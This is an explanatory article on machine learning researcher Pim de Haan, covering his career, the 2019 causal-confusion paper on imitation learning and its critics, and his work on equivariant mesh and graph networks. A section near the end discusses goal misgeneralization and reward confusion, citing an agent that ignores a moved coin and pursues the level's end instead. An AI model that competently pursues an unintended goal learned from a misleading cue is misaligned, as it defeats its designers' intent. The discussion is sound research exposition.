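# Pim de Haan: career, research on imitation learning and work on symmetry in neural networks

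## Education and positions, from Cambridge and Amsterdam to CuspAI

Pim de Haan is a machine learning researcher who mainly studies symmetry, including how to build neural networks that treat a molecule, surface or graph the same way however it is turned or labelled. He holds a doctorate from the University of Amsterdam and worked at Qualcomm AI Research, the chip maker's research arm, before moving to CuspAI, a company that uses AI to search for new materials. His earlier work was on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. It began with his master's thesis and led to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), which he wrote with Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine.

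De Haan summarizes his career in a few sentences on his personal page but gives no dates for his positions. The available dates come from the University of Amsterdam, ELLIS (a European network of AI researchers) and his papers, and they leave gaps.

### Two master's degrees and a thesis in Berkeley

De Haan has master's degrees in theoretical physics from Cambridge and in AI from Amsterdam. He wrote his master's thesis on what he calls causal imitation learning while he was a visiting scholar at the Robotic AI and Learning Lab of the University of California, Berkeley, where Levine supervised him. The 2019 paper is on the same subject. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, selected it for an oral presentation, as it did with only 0.5% of submissions, according to de Haan.

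An imitation learner acquires a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does and is usually represented here by a neural network. The simplest way to learn a policy is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. An engineer records each observation with the action the expert took, then trains the policy to predict the action from the observation. Nobody has to write down a goal or a reward, and the policy never has to act during training.

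Problems start when the cloned policy drives the car itself. On a straight road, the human driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded image shows the road from there. The policy copies the driver well but not perfectly, and at some point it steers slightly too far to the left. The camera now shows a view that hardly occurs in the recordings, so the policy's next prediction is worse, and the car drifts further, where the view is even less familiar. This difference between the situations in a model's training and those in which it is used is called distributional shift.

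Unlike predictions in most supervised learning, a policy's actions affect what it sees next, so one error can lead to others. Suppose the policy errs 1% of the time on views like those in the recordings, and the drive lasts 100 steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number of wrong actions would be one. In the worst case, the first error takes the car somewhere the recordings never went, and every later action is wrong too. The chance that the first error has happened by step *t* is 1 − 0.99^*t*, and adding this up over the 100 steps gives about 37 wrong actions. More generally, with an error rate ε and *T* steps, the expected number of wrong actions rises from ε*T* to roughly ε*T*²/2, as long as ε*T* is well below one. Doubling the length of the drive then roughly quadruples the number of wrong actions. A car that can find its way back to the middle makes fewer errors than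 in this worst case.

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine call this causal confusion.

### First papers on symmetry

De Haan published on symmetry before he began his doctorate. The University of Amsterdam lists him as second author, after Luca Falorsi, of *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding*, a paper for a 2018 workshop in Stockholm, and of *Reparameterizing Distributions on Lie Groups*, which appeared in 2019. He and Falorsi also wrote a second workshop paper on auto-encoders in 2018, without other co-authors.

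An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. A Lie group is a continuous family of transformations, such as all the rotations of an object in space. Photos of a mug on a turntable look almost the same at 359 degrees and at 1 degree, because the angles form a circle. If the code is a position on a straight line, no continuous rule can give every angle its own position, since a circle does not fit into a line without a cut or an overlap. If the code is a position on a circle, each angle can have its own position, and the match is "homeomorphic", meaning that it is one-to-one and continuous in both directions.

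His later work asks for symmetry in the network as a whole, and the property it needs is equivariance. A network *f* is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way:

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input and *g* is a transformation, such as a rotation. For example, a network might receive the positions of two atoms and return the force on the first. If the second atom lies to the east, suppose the network returns a force of 2 units pointing east. If the pair then rotates a quarter turn, so that the second atom lies to the north, the force should become 2 units pointing north. An equivariant network gives that answer by construction, even if its training data contained no pair that pointed north. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, with no guarantee that it will hold exactly.

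Some outputs should not change when the input is rotated. The energy of the two atoms, for instance, is the same in every orientation. In *BLIPs*, a paper on models of atomic forces, Coscia, de Haan and Welling (2025) treat this property, called invariance, as a special case of equivariance.

The two ideas of this period are more closely related than they look. For an ordinary network, a rotated molecule may be a new situation, with all the risks of distributional shift. A network with rotational equivariance treats it as the same molecule in a different orientation. But equivariance removes only the shifts that its designer foresaw and could write down as transformations, which seldom include a car being at the edge of its lane.

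### The doctorate and Qualcomm

De Haan did his doctorate in the Amsterdam Machine Learning Lab under Max Welling and Taco Cohen. ELLIS's list of doctoral students places him on the network's industry track with Qualcomm AI Research. In his profile on the laboratory's site, he describes himself as a doctoral student with Welling and a research associate at Qualcomm with Cohen. He later became a senior researcher at Qualcomm, though he does not say when he took that position or when he left.

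ELLIS lists de Haan's doctorate as running from 1 April 2019 to 1 April 2023, but the University of Amsterdam awarded the degree on 20 May 2025, for the 317-page thesis *Machine learning with generalised symmetries* (2025). Welling supervised the doctorate and Cohen co-supervised it, according to the university's notice of the defence, *Machine learning met gegeneraliseerde symmetrieën*.

De Haan probably joined CuspAI before he defended his doctorate. On his personal page, he writes about both the doctorate and Qualcomm in the past tense and gives CuspAI as his current employer. The first two papers listed there are for NeurIPS 2024, and one is still marked "to appear". The conference takes place in December, so the text most likely dates from late 2024. If so, he joined CuspAI in the year it was founded, some months before he received his degree.

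De Haan originally planned to cover both symmetry and causality in his doctorate, which ELLIS listed under the title "Building the mathematical structure of symmetries and causality into neural networks". The work on symmetry belongs to geometric deep learning, the field that designs neural networks around the symmetries and geometry of their data. He had already extended the mathematics from groups of symmetries to groupoids, which also allow transformations between different objects. He meant to go on to causality using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. In his laboratory profile he wrote of connecting the two fields.

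De Haan also lectured on the category theory in his papers. On 31 October 2022 he gave the fourth lecture of the online course "Categories for AI", titled "Geometric Deep Learning & Naturality". De Haan (2022) announced it to the participants two days earlier in *Week 4*. Naturality is a condition from category theory that generalizes equivariance. Six weeks after the lecture, a participant wrote to ask for the overview papers he had offered in it, on whether equivariant networks do better than ordinary ones at certain tasks.

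In the abstract of his thesis, de Haan says that building symmetry into a network improved performance in every case the first part covers, but he and his co-authors picked those cases because they have symmetry. In the 2025 paper, Coscia and colleagues trained two standard graph networks on a simulated system of interacting bodies, and the equivariant one had a mean squared error 43% lower than the other, averaged over four random starts. That gap may not all come from symmetry, since the two designs may differ in other ways. A system of bodies in empty space also suits the equivariant design about as well as any task could.

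The causal half of the plan was less successful. On his personal page, de Haan says that he dipped his toes in causality "but decided that it wasn't for me", without giving a reason. He somewhat understates his work on the subject. Of the 13 papers on the same page, 3 are about causality, the first from 2019 and the last from 2024, and the second part of his thesis includes work on learning causal models from data. The 2024 paper also returns to imitation learning. Still, he evidently no longer regards causality as his subject, and neither of his two 2025 papers from CuspAI is about it.

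### CuspAI

Chad Edwards and Max Welling founded CuspAI, de Haan's present employer, in 2024. Welling had supervised de Haan's doctorate and in between had been a vice president at Qualcomm Technologies, according to a biography from the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning gathering. The biography gives no years for that post, so it is unclear whether he and de Haan overlapped there. Other colleagues also moved to CuspAI, including Johann Brehmer, who wrote five papers with de Haan between 2022 and 2024. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on materials for carbon capture, lists both men under CuspAI.

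Carbon capture was CuspAI's first stated aim. When the company moved into a University of Amsterdam building, Welling gave a talk to the Informatics Institute, where de Haan did his doctorate. The university's short notice of the talk, *Pitch from new tenant CuspAI in LAB42* (2024), discusses only materials that can capture CO2 from the atmosphere or from chimneys and store it. Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 CuspAI had joined Meta's AI research group and the Georgia Institute of Technology in a project on capturing CO2 from the air. De Haan describes his own job as discovering materials for carbon capture with simulation and machine learning.

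In July 2026 CuspAI confirmed a funding round of $450 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion, according to *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026). The American venture capital firms Kleiner Perkins and NEA led the round, and the British government investment fund Sovereign AI (2026) announced that it had taken part. On the same day CuspAI launched its AI Materials Foundry, a coalition of more than 45 companies and laboratories that plan to pool data, lab facilities and computing power. Nvidia supplies computing power, and Meta supplies a model for simulating atoms.

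By late November 2026, CuspAI's home page, *Join the materials discovery revolution*, listed semiconductors ahead of energy and climate among the company's fields. The method described there starts with a specification of the material a customer wants. Models then generate candidates and simulate their properties, a laboratory makes and tests the promising ones, and the last step is to scale up production. De Haan's published work for the company mostly concerns the simulation step. Welling, previously chief AI officer, was by then chief technology officer.

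CuspAI says it has raised over $650 million in total. Baijens (2026) gives the total as 700 million euros in *Max Welling over AI, CuspAI en de parallellen tussen AI en quantumfysica*, a Dutch notice of an interview with Welling. The figures do not match, since $650 million is about 556 million euros at the exchange rate in Dina's report. The company's own figure is probably more reliable.

It is uncertain whether de Haan still works at CuspAI at the end of 2026. The last dated paper that gives CuspAI as his affiliation is the one with Coscia and Welling, from August 2025. His personal page still named the company as his employer in December 2025, but the text may date from late 2024 and not have been updated since. CuspAI's home page did not list him in November 2026, but it names only leaders and advisers, so his absence does not suggest that he has left.

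## Causal confusion: when an imitator learns the wrong cue

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two driving policies trained on the same human driver's actions. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well on recorded data, but only the policy with less information drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the policy that receives the full image has learned to brake only when the light is on.

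The light is an excellent cue in the recordings because people brake for more than an instant. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames and the driver brakes 20 times, for many frames each time. In every frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the driver only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, which makes 40 errors, or 0.4% of frames. A policy that looks for pedestrians and occasionally misses one could easily do worse. On the road, though, the policy that follows the light never brakes, because the light is off when the car sets out and only braking would turn it on.

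Engineers normally test a model on recordings held out of training. That doesn't reveal the problem here, because the same driver made those recordings, and the light and the braking go together just as closely in them. The 20 frames in which braking begins matter most, but they are only 0.2% of the data, so errors in them barely change the average error.

The previous moment is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. A pedestrian made the driver brake, which turned the light on. One frame later the pedestrian is usually still there, so the driver is still braking. De Haan and colleagues use the notation of interventions to distinguish causes from correlates. The probability *p*(*A* | *X*) describes the driver's action *A* when the light happens to be on, while *p*(*A* | do(*X*)) describes it when somebody switches the light on from outside, which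 would not make the driver brake. A policy in use is in something like the second situation, since its own actions now determine what it sees. De Haan and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that a model that correctly predicts the effects of all such interventions must have the right set of causes.

### Searching for the right inputs

If the engineers knew the light was the problem, they could cover it. The method in the 2019 paper is for cases where they don't know which cue is the problem.

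Statistics on the recordings alone may not reveal which variables cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard test on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They gave the policy three variables: two that influence the expert, and the previous action, which does not. The test measures how much information each variable still carries about the expert's next action once the past is known. Each variable carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits by itself, but less than 0.03 bits given the past, and the previous action had the most left. By this test, none of the three would count as a cause. The test fails because the past already determines the car's present state, so the true causes add almost no information.

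The method starts by training one network to imitate the expert from every possible selection of inputs. With *n* variables, a selection is a mask *G*, a list of *n* ones and zeros, in which a one means that the policy may use the variable. There are 2^*n* masks. The policy for a given mask is

π_*G*(*X*) = *f*([*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*])

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the square brackets join the result to the mask itself. Suppose the state is (light on, no pedestrian, speed 30), written as (1, 0, 30), and the mask is (0, 1, 1). The network then receives (0, 0, 30, 0, 1, 1). The second half is necessary because the first two zeros mean different things: the mask hides the light, whereas the pedestrian really is absent. During training the computer draws masks at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever remains.

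The 2019 paper gives two ways to find the right mask. In the first, the computer draws a mask, runs the policy for that mask for an episode and records the total reward. After each episode it fits a linear regression of the rewards on the masks, which gives every variable a weight *w*. It then draws new masks with probability proportional to exp(⟨*w*, *G*⟩), where ⟨*w*, *G*⟩ is the sum of the weights of the variables that the mask lets through, so helpful variables appear more and more often. In the end it keeps the variables with positive weights. A state with 30 variables has about a billion masks but only 30 weights, so the search can be short, but the method has to assume that the variables' contributions add up.

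The other way is to ask the expert. The computer collects states by running a mixture of the policies and picks the ones where the policies disagree most, and the expert says what they would do in each. A frame with a pedestrian in the road and the light off is useful, because policies that rely on the light will keep driving and the others will brake. The computer then chooses the mask whose policy best predicts the expert's answers.

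Both methods lose some of the appeal of behavioural cloning, because the search by episodes needs a reward and practice, and the search by queries needs an expert who is available to answer them.

### The experiments and the reviewers' doubts

De Haan and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. To create a misleading cue, they added the previous action to the input, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a symbol on the screen in the Atari games. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

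The extra information lowered the reward in all five tasks, although every policy had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policy with the symbol predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it but played worse.

Searching by episodes closed most of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and it found the correct masks. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. GAIL learned about equally well with and without the extra input, so causal confusion doesn't explain why it needed so many episodes.

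An Atari screen consists of pixels rather than meaningful variables, so de Haan and colleagues first compressed it with an auto-encoder, to 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. The compression itself reduced the reward somewhat. The search by episodes matched a policy that used compressed screens without the symbol on Pong and UpNDown. On Enduro it improved but did not fully match that policy.

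Expert queries worked on MountainCar and Hopper, and needed far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert about the states a learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, the tasks closest to real camera input, expert queries were ineffective, and the method worked only when a reward was available. De Haan and colleagues attributed the failure of expert queries to agreement with the expert being an imperfect substitute for reward.

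De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a more realistic setting, by Wang and colleagues, who had trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's own past path to the input improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance driven fell from 268.95 to 144.92, and average collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49, with a wide spread in both cases. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. That goes a little too far, because other faults of a policy with a long history could also make it predict better but drive worse.

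All the reviewers recommended acceptance, according to the NeurIPS (2019) summary, but one of the full reviews on the NeurIPS site questions whether the method is practical outside a simulator. Nobody can place an expert in an arbitrary state, and an expert who only imagines the situation may answer badly. Letting a half-trained policy act in the real world to collect rewards may be unsafe. The paper has no good answer to this. It proposes the search by episodes partly to avoid putting a human driver in dangerous situations, but that search puts the learner in them instead.

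The same reviewer doubted that real observations separate neatly into causes and irrelevant variables, as the masks require. De Haan and colleagues tested this by rotating the MountainCar state, so that each number became a mixture of the original three. Mixing the variables lowered the reward from -137 to -145 with 30 episodes, and from -140 to -165 with 20 expert queries. The reviewer welcomed the test, but the results support the doubt more than they remove it, because camera images also mix variables. In their conclusion, de Haan and colleagues concede that they had validated the solution only in fairly simple synthetic settings.

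Another reviewer asked whether the lesson was simply not to give an imitator its own past actions. That would be enough for Hopper. But a driving policy needs some history to judge how fast other cars are moving, and any history also shows what its own car has just done.

### Wrong cause or too little data?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that the problem exists but reject the causal diagnosis. They argue that a confounder makes *p*(*A* | *X*) differ from *p*(*A* | do(*X*)) only if it is hidden, and that the policy in the 2019 experiments could see every relevant variable. The recordings are then enough to identify the right policy. In the braking example, the driver brakes in 20 frames while the light is off. A policy that brakes for pedestrians, whatever the light does, fits both those frames and the rest. With enough data and a flexible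 enough network, ordinary behavioural cloning would find that policy.

On this account, the failure comes from limited data or a limited network. The policy errs mostly in the few frames where the light doesn't match the driver's action, and once the policy is driving, its own actions make such situations common. Spencer and colleagues regard this as distributional shift, made worse by the feedback from action to input. They propose measuring the shift in a simulator and correcting the training for it, without going back to the expert. This works if the expert visited, at least occasionally, every state that the learner will reach. If the learner reaches states the expert never visited, it may still have to query the expert.

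The 2019 results partly support Spencer and colleagues. In some tasks the policy with the extra input caught up once it had many more demonstrations, but in others it failed completely. Spencer and colleagues also accept that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data, and that the 2019 method can need far fewer queries than DAgger. They are right about the definition, but demonstrations are always limited, so an engineer still has to deal with the brake light.

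The problem persists in robotics, where demonstrations are especially scarce. *BPP* (2026) reports that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, and that adding past observations often makes them worse. Its method gives the policy a few meaningful past frames instead of the whole history. In a simple task from *Workspace Models* (2026), an agent has to move to +1 or -1 but sees which only once, at a random moment. The agent needs memory to do this, but learning from the full history takes more data than robot projects usually have.

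Other work replaces the expert queries and rewards of the 2019 paper with something easier to obtain. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary a system's starting state and use the results to decide which variables to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the procedure never masks a true cause. But it still requires separate variables, and they tested it on only two simple control systems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look, on the assumption that a driver who brakes for a pedestrian looks at the pedestrian.

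The term "causal confusion" has also broadened. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies it to a robot that relies on the surroundings of its target and fails when they change slightly. The misleading cue in that case need not be related to the robot's past actions.

### When the expert knows more than the imitator

In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022; journal version 2024), Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues study a confounder that is hidden, whereas they describe the state in the 2019 setting as fully observed, as Spencer and colleagues do.

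Their example is a driver who has heard the weather forecast and slows down when there may be ice. The imitator has no forecast, so it has to infer whether there is ice from what has happened so far. In the recordings, the car's speed is a good clue because the driver chose it knowing the forecast. When the imitator drives, it may treat its own speed as the same kind of clue and infer from going fast that there is no ice.

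A small gambling problem illustrates this with exact numbers. A machine has five arms. One special arm pays out with probability 3/4, and each of the others pays out with probability 1/4. The expert knows which arm is special and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. The imitator does not know, so it starts by giving each arm a 1/5 probability of being the special one. Suppose it pulls one arm and gets nothing.

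A naive imitator, trained by behavioural cloning on whole histories, treats the pull as if the expert had made it. Its belief that this arm is special becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 1/3

After the arm fails, the imitator assigns a higher probability to it being the special arm. The expert is six times as likely to pull the special arm as any other particular arm, while a failure is a third as likely on it, so each failed pull doubles the odds that the arm is special. After a second failure, the imitator puts that probability at 1/2.

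The correct imitator treats its own pull as an intervention. It chose the arm without knowing anything, so only the missing payout counts as evidence:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.25 / 3.25 = 1/13

After a second failure, the belief is 1/37. Over many pulls this imitator comes to behave like the expert, while the naive one tends to repeat itself.

Correcting for distributional shift would not help the naive imitator. As *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, such corrections change the states on which training compares the imitator with the expert. The imitator still learns to predict the expert's action given its own observations, which is the wrong thing to learn here.

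Vuorio and colleagues instead let an agent explore the environment without knowing the hidden variable. Its actions carry no information about the variable, so a network trained on this experience has to infer the variable from how the environment responds. They then use this network to estimate the hidden variable in each of the expert's recordings, and train a policy to copy the expert given that estimate. Once trained, the agent keeps updating the estimate as it acts.

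They tested the method on the five-armed machine and on three simulated control tasks. In one task, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the expert had this information. The naive imitator did much worse than an imitator that was also given the hidden variable, even though the researchers generated fresh expert data throughout training. More data therefore did not solve the problem, unlike in the case that Spencer and colleagues describe. The new method matched DAgger on two of the control tasks and came close on the third, without querying the expert.

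It does need practice in the environment, and it assumes that the hidden variable stays the same for a whole episode. A road with a single icy stretch would violate that assumption. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can be enough in principle, but the proof requires infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, in which the expert repeatedly tries every action in every state.

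### Relation to goal misgeneralization

The brake light example resembles a problem that AI safety researchers later called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went past the obstacles to the end.

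The ambiguity is the same, since going for the coin and going to the right earned the same reward in training, much as the light and the pedestrian predicted nearly the same braking. The remedies are related too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. Random placement is an intervention on the coin's position that breaks its correlation with the end of the level.

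There is little sign, however, that the 2019 paper influenced this work. Langosco and colleagues do not cite it, and neither does *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Langosco and colleagues say two other works from 2019 were perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between an agent that loses its competence and one that keeps it but pursues the wrong goal. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine do not discuss alignment in their paper, and de Haan does not seem to have made any public statements on AI safety.

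That distinction also weakens the resemblance. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues do not count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent no longer did anything coherent. They do count a case where the agent kept losing reward because it skilfully followed a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. For their examples, they require the agent to still be nearly optimal at some non-trivial task.

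A car that never brakes probably fails the requirement that a policy remain competent at some task, since repeating the last action is hardly a task. The 2019 experiments cannot settle this, because low reward alone does not show whether a policy was incompetent or good at something else. Shah and colleagues are less strict in an appendix, where they count a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to look for rulers in the photographs. By that standard, "brake when the light is on" could also count as a goal, but calling it a goal then explains very little. The 2019 paper anticipates the misleading correlate and the failure that tests on training-like data miss, but not the intact competence that makes goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than an ordinary breakdown.

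Kirk and Krueger later connected the two ideas in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*. They argue that large models trained only to predict a fixed dataset may become causally confused, which could lead either to incompetence or to the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Krueger is also one of Langosco's co-authors. One commenter objected that the issue is much more about capabilities than alignment, and another that a model could learn about causes from what people write about them.

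The connection is closest in systems that learn the goal itself from data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) cites the 2019 paper and extends its idea to systems that infer a reward from people's preferences. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) adds that earlier work treated causal confusion as a cause of complete failure, although it can also make agents optimize for the wrong goal. A competent agent can do this if its learned reward depends on a misleading cue.

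## From symmetry groups to groupoids: meshes, graphs and the doctoral thesis

De Haan's doctoral work deals with irrelevant information that engineers introduce when they store a surface or a graph in a computer. They have to make arbitrary choices, such as which direction counts as zero degrees or which node is number 1. An ordinary network may come to rely on these choices, much as an imitator relies on a brake light. De Haan looked for networks that give equivalent results whatever the choice, first on surfaces and then on graphs, and later applied similar mathematics to causal models.

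### Surfaces without a preferred direction

A mesh represents a surface, such as the skin of a human body, by points (vertices) and the edges between them, which enclose small flat faces. The simplest way to run a neural network on a mesh is to forget its shape and keep only the edges. A graph convolutional network then computes a new feature, a list of numbers, for each vertex *p* from its old feature and those of its neighbours *q*:

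*f*′(*p*) = *S* *f*(*p*) + Σ *K* *f*(*q*)

The sum runs over the neighbours, and *S* and *K* are matrices of learned weights. Since *K* is the same for every neighbour, one such layer cannot distinguish a dark line that runs straight through a vertex from one that turns a corner there. A network for photographs can distinguish them because it has a separate weight for each direction.

In *Gauge Equivariant Mesh CNNs* (2020), De Haan, Weiler and colleagues let *K* depend on the angle θ at which each neighbour lies. Measuring an angle requires a reference direction. The bottom edge of a photograph provides one, but a curved surface has no such line, so the computer picks an arbitrary neighbour of each vertex as the reference, and this choice is called the gauge.

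If the new feature is a plain number, such as a brightness, it has to be the same for every choice of reference. That forces *K*(θ) to be the same at every angle, and the sense of direction is gone again. The way out is to compute an arrow that lies on the surface. The arrow itself must not depend on the reference, but the two coefficients that describe it may, provided that they rotate with the reference. If the reference turns by an angle *g*, the condition is

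*K*(θ − *g*) = *R*(−*g*) *K*(θ)

where *R* is the ordinary rotation matrix. One solution is *K*(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), which makes each neighbour pull the arrow towards itself in proportion to its value.

Suppose a vertex has a neighbour A with value 3 and a neighbour B with value 1, a quarter turn anticlockwise from A. With A as the reference, the angles are 0° and 90°, and the result is 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1), or three steps towards A and one towards B. With B as the reference, the angles are −90° and 0°, and the result is 3·(0, −1) + 1·(1, 0) = (1, −3). This is the same arrow with different coefficients, since A lies a quarter turn clockwise from B and the result is still three steps towards A and one towards B.

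Later layers take arrows as input too, and can use features that turn two or more times as fast as the reference. The general constraint is

*K*(θ − *g*) = ρ′(−*g*) *K*(θ) ρ(*g*)

where ρ and ρ′ are the matrices that describe how the input and output features change when the reference turns. The equation is linear, so de Haan and colleagues can list all its basic solutions in advance. Training only has to find how much of each to use.

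Adding up arrows from different vertices raises another problem, because each vertex has its own reference. On a flat surface the correction is simple. If the reference at *q* points 30° anticlockwise of the one at *p*, an arrow at 10° in *q*'s terms is at 40° in *p*'s. On a curved surface, the planes that touch the surface at *p* and *q* are also tilted against each other, so the computer first rotates *q*'s plane until it is parallel to *p*'s. Geometers call this parallel transport. With *t* for the resulting correction angle, the whole layer is

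*f*′(*p*) = *S* *f*(*p*) + Σ *K*(θ) ρ(*t*) *f*(*q*)

The steps between these layers are only approximately equivariant. They sample each feature at *N* angles, and are exactly equivariant only when the reference turns by a multiple of 1/*N* of a full circle.

De Haan and colleagues first tested the network on handwritten digits drawn on meshes of 28 by 28 vertices. It misclassified 0.60% of them on a flat mesh, compared with 19.80% for a graph network of the same size that did not use direction. Bending the mesh without stretching it made no difference, since the network uses only distances and angles within the surface. Stretching did matter, and networks trained on the roughest meshes did no better than guessing on smooth ones.

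The harder test was FAUST, a set of 100 meshes of human bodies in various poses, 80 of them for training. For each of a mesh's 6,890 vertices, the network has to identify the matching point on the body, such as the tip of the left thumb. The new network identified 99.73% of vertices correctly, and the plain graph network 1.40%. A third network had directional weights but was not equivariant, and took its reference directions from the local shape of the surface. It reached 73.00%, which shows that directional weights alone were not enough to match the new network.

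The best result, 99.89%, came from a version that broke the symmetry in its final layers. Only this version beat the earlier method SpiralNet++, which had reached 99.8%, although De Haan and colleagues write that their network outperforms prior work. All FAUST meshes connect their vertices in the same way, so the arbitrary choices probably carry some information about which vertex is which. Unlike SpiralNet++, the equivariant network does not depend on such uniform meshes, but testing on FAUST cannot reveal this advantage. Later work on meshes, including *Equivariant Mesh Attention Networks* (2022), builds on the same layer.

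### Graphs and groupoids

On a mesh, the same group of rotations applies at every vertex, but on a graph the symmetry can vary from node to node. One node may have three interchangeable neighbours, which can be rearranged in six ways, while the next has neighbours that all differ. Because no single group describes the symmetry at both nodes, *Natural Graph Networks* (De Haan, Cohen and Welling, 2020) replaces the group with a groupoid.

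A groupoid consists of objects and reversible arrows between them. An arrow from A to B can combine with an arrow from B to C to give one from A to C, but not with an arrow that starts somewhere else. A group is a groupoid with only one object, so any two of its arrows can combine. In the graph paper, the objects are graphs with numbered nodes, and an arrow is a renumbering that turns one graph into another and preserves the edges.

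A path of three nodes can be numbered in three ways that give different lists of edges, depending on whether the middle node is 1, 2 or 3, so it appears as three objects. Two arrows lead from each of these objects to each of the others, because the ends of the path can be swapped. A triangle of three nodes is a single object, since every numbering gives the same edges. No arrow connects the triangle to a path.

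The network may use a different layer for every object, as long as the layers agree along the arrows. If *K* is the layer for graph *G*, *L* is the layer for graph *H*, and φ is an arrow from *G* to *H*, the condition is

ρ′(φ) ∘ *K* = *L* ∘ ρ(φ)

Here ρ(φ) renumbers the input features, ρ′(φ) renumbers the output features, and ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first. The naturality condition requires that applying one graph's layer and then renumbering gives the same result as renumbering and then applying the other graph's layer. When *G* and *H* are the same graph, this condition reduces to equivariance under that graph's symmetries.

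Let *G* be the path 1–2–3, with the values (5, 2, 7) on its nodes. Suppose *K* gives each end three times the middle value and gives the middle the sum of the ends, so the output is (6, 12, 6). Let φ exchange the numbers 1 and 2, which turns *G* into the path 2–1–3 and the values into (2, 5, 7). Naturality requires *L* to return (12, 6, 6), so it has to apply the same rule with node 1 in the middle. The engineer's choice of *K* therefore determines the rules for the other two numberings.

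The path's only symmetry is the exchange of its ends, so the engineer can choose five independent weights for the linear layer *K*: from an end to itself, from an end to the other end, from an end to the middle, from the middle to an end, and from the middle to itself. An ordinary permutation-equivariant layer uses the same map for every graph with three nodes, and that map must respect all six ways of shuffling the nodes. It therefore has only two weights, one for a node's own value and one for the sum of the other values, and cannot implement the rule in the example.

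Such a network can still distinguish a path from a triangle, because its input includes the edges. Earlier work had shown that networks of this kind are universal, meaning that they can approximate any suitable function. Naturality therefore gives more freedom in designing each layer, but does not extend what a large enough network could compute in principle.

A separate layer for every graph would be useless for learning, since most large graphs occur only once in a dataset. De Haan and colleagues instead apply the condition to neighbourhoods. Each edge carries a message from one node to the other, and two edges share weights if their neighbourhoods match. They prove that a network built this way also satisfies the condition for whole graphs. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of edges.

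In irregular graphs, such as social networks, even neighbourhoods rarely match. The practical version, GCN², therefore replaces separate weights with a small graph network, which it runs on the surroundings of each edge to compute the message. This small network is permutation-equivariant, which guarantees naturality.

GCN² can distinguish graphs that ordinary message passing cannot. For example, every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six nodes and in a pair of separate triangles, so if all nodes start with the same value, an ordinary network computes the same thing for both graphs. GCN² processes each edge together with the nodes next to it, which form a row of four nodes in the ring but a closed triangle in the other graph. De Haan and colleagues also tested it on 15 strongly regular graphs, which are harder to distinguish because the number of neighbours two nodes share depends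 only on whether those nodes are connected. With random weights, GCN² distinguished every pair, while an ordinary graph network and a more computationally demanding global method distinguished none.

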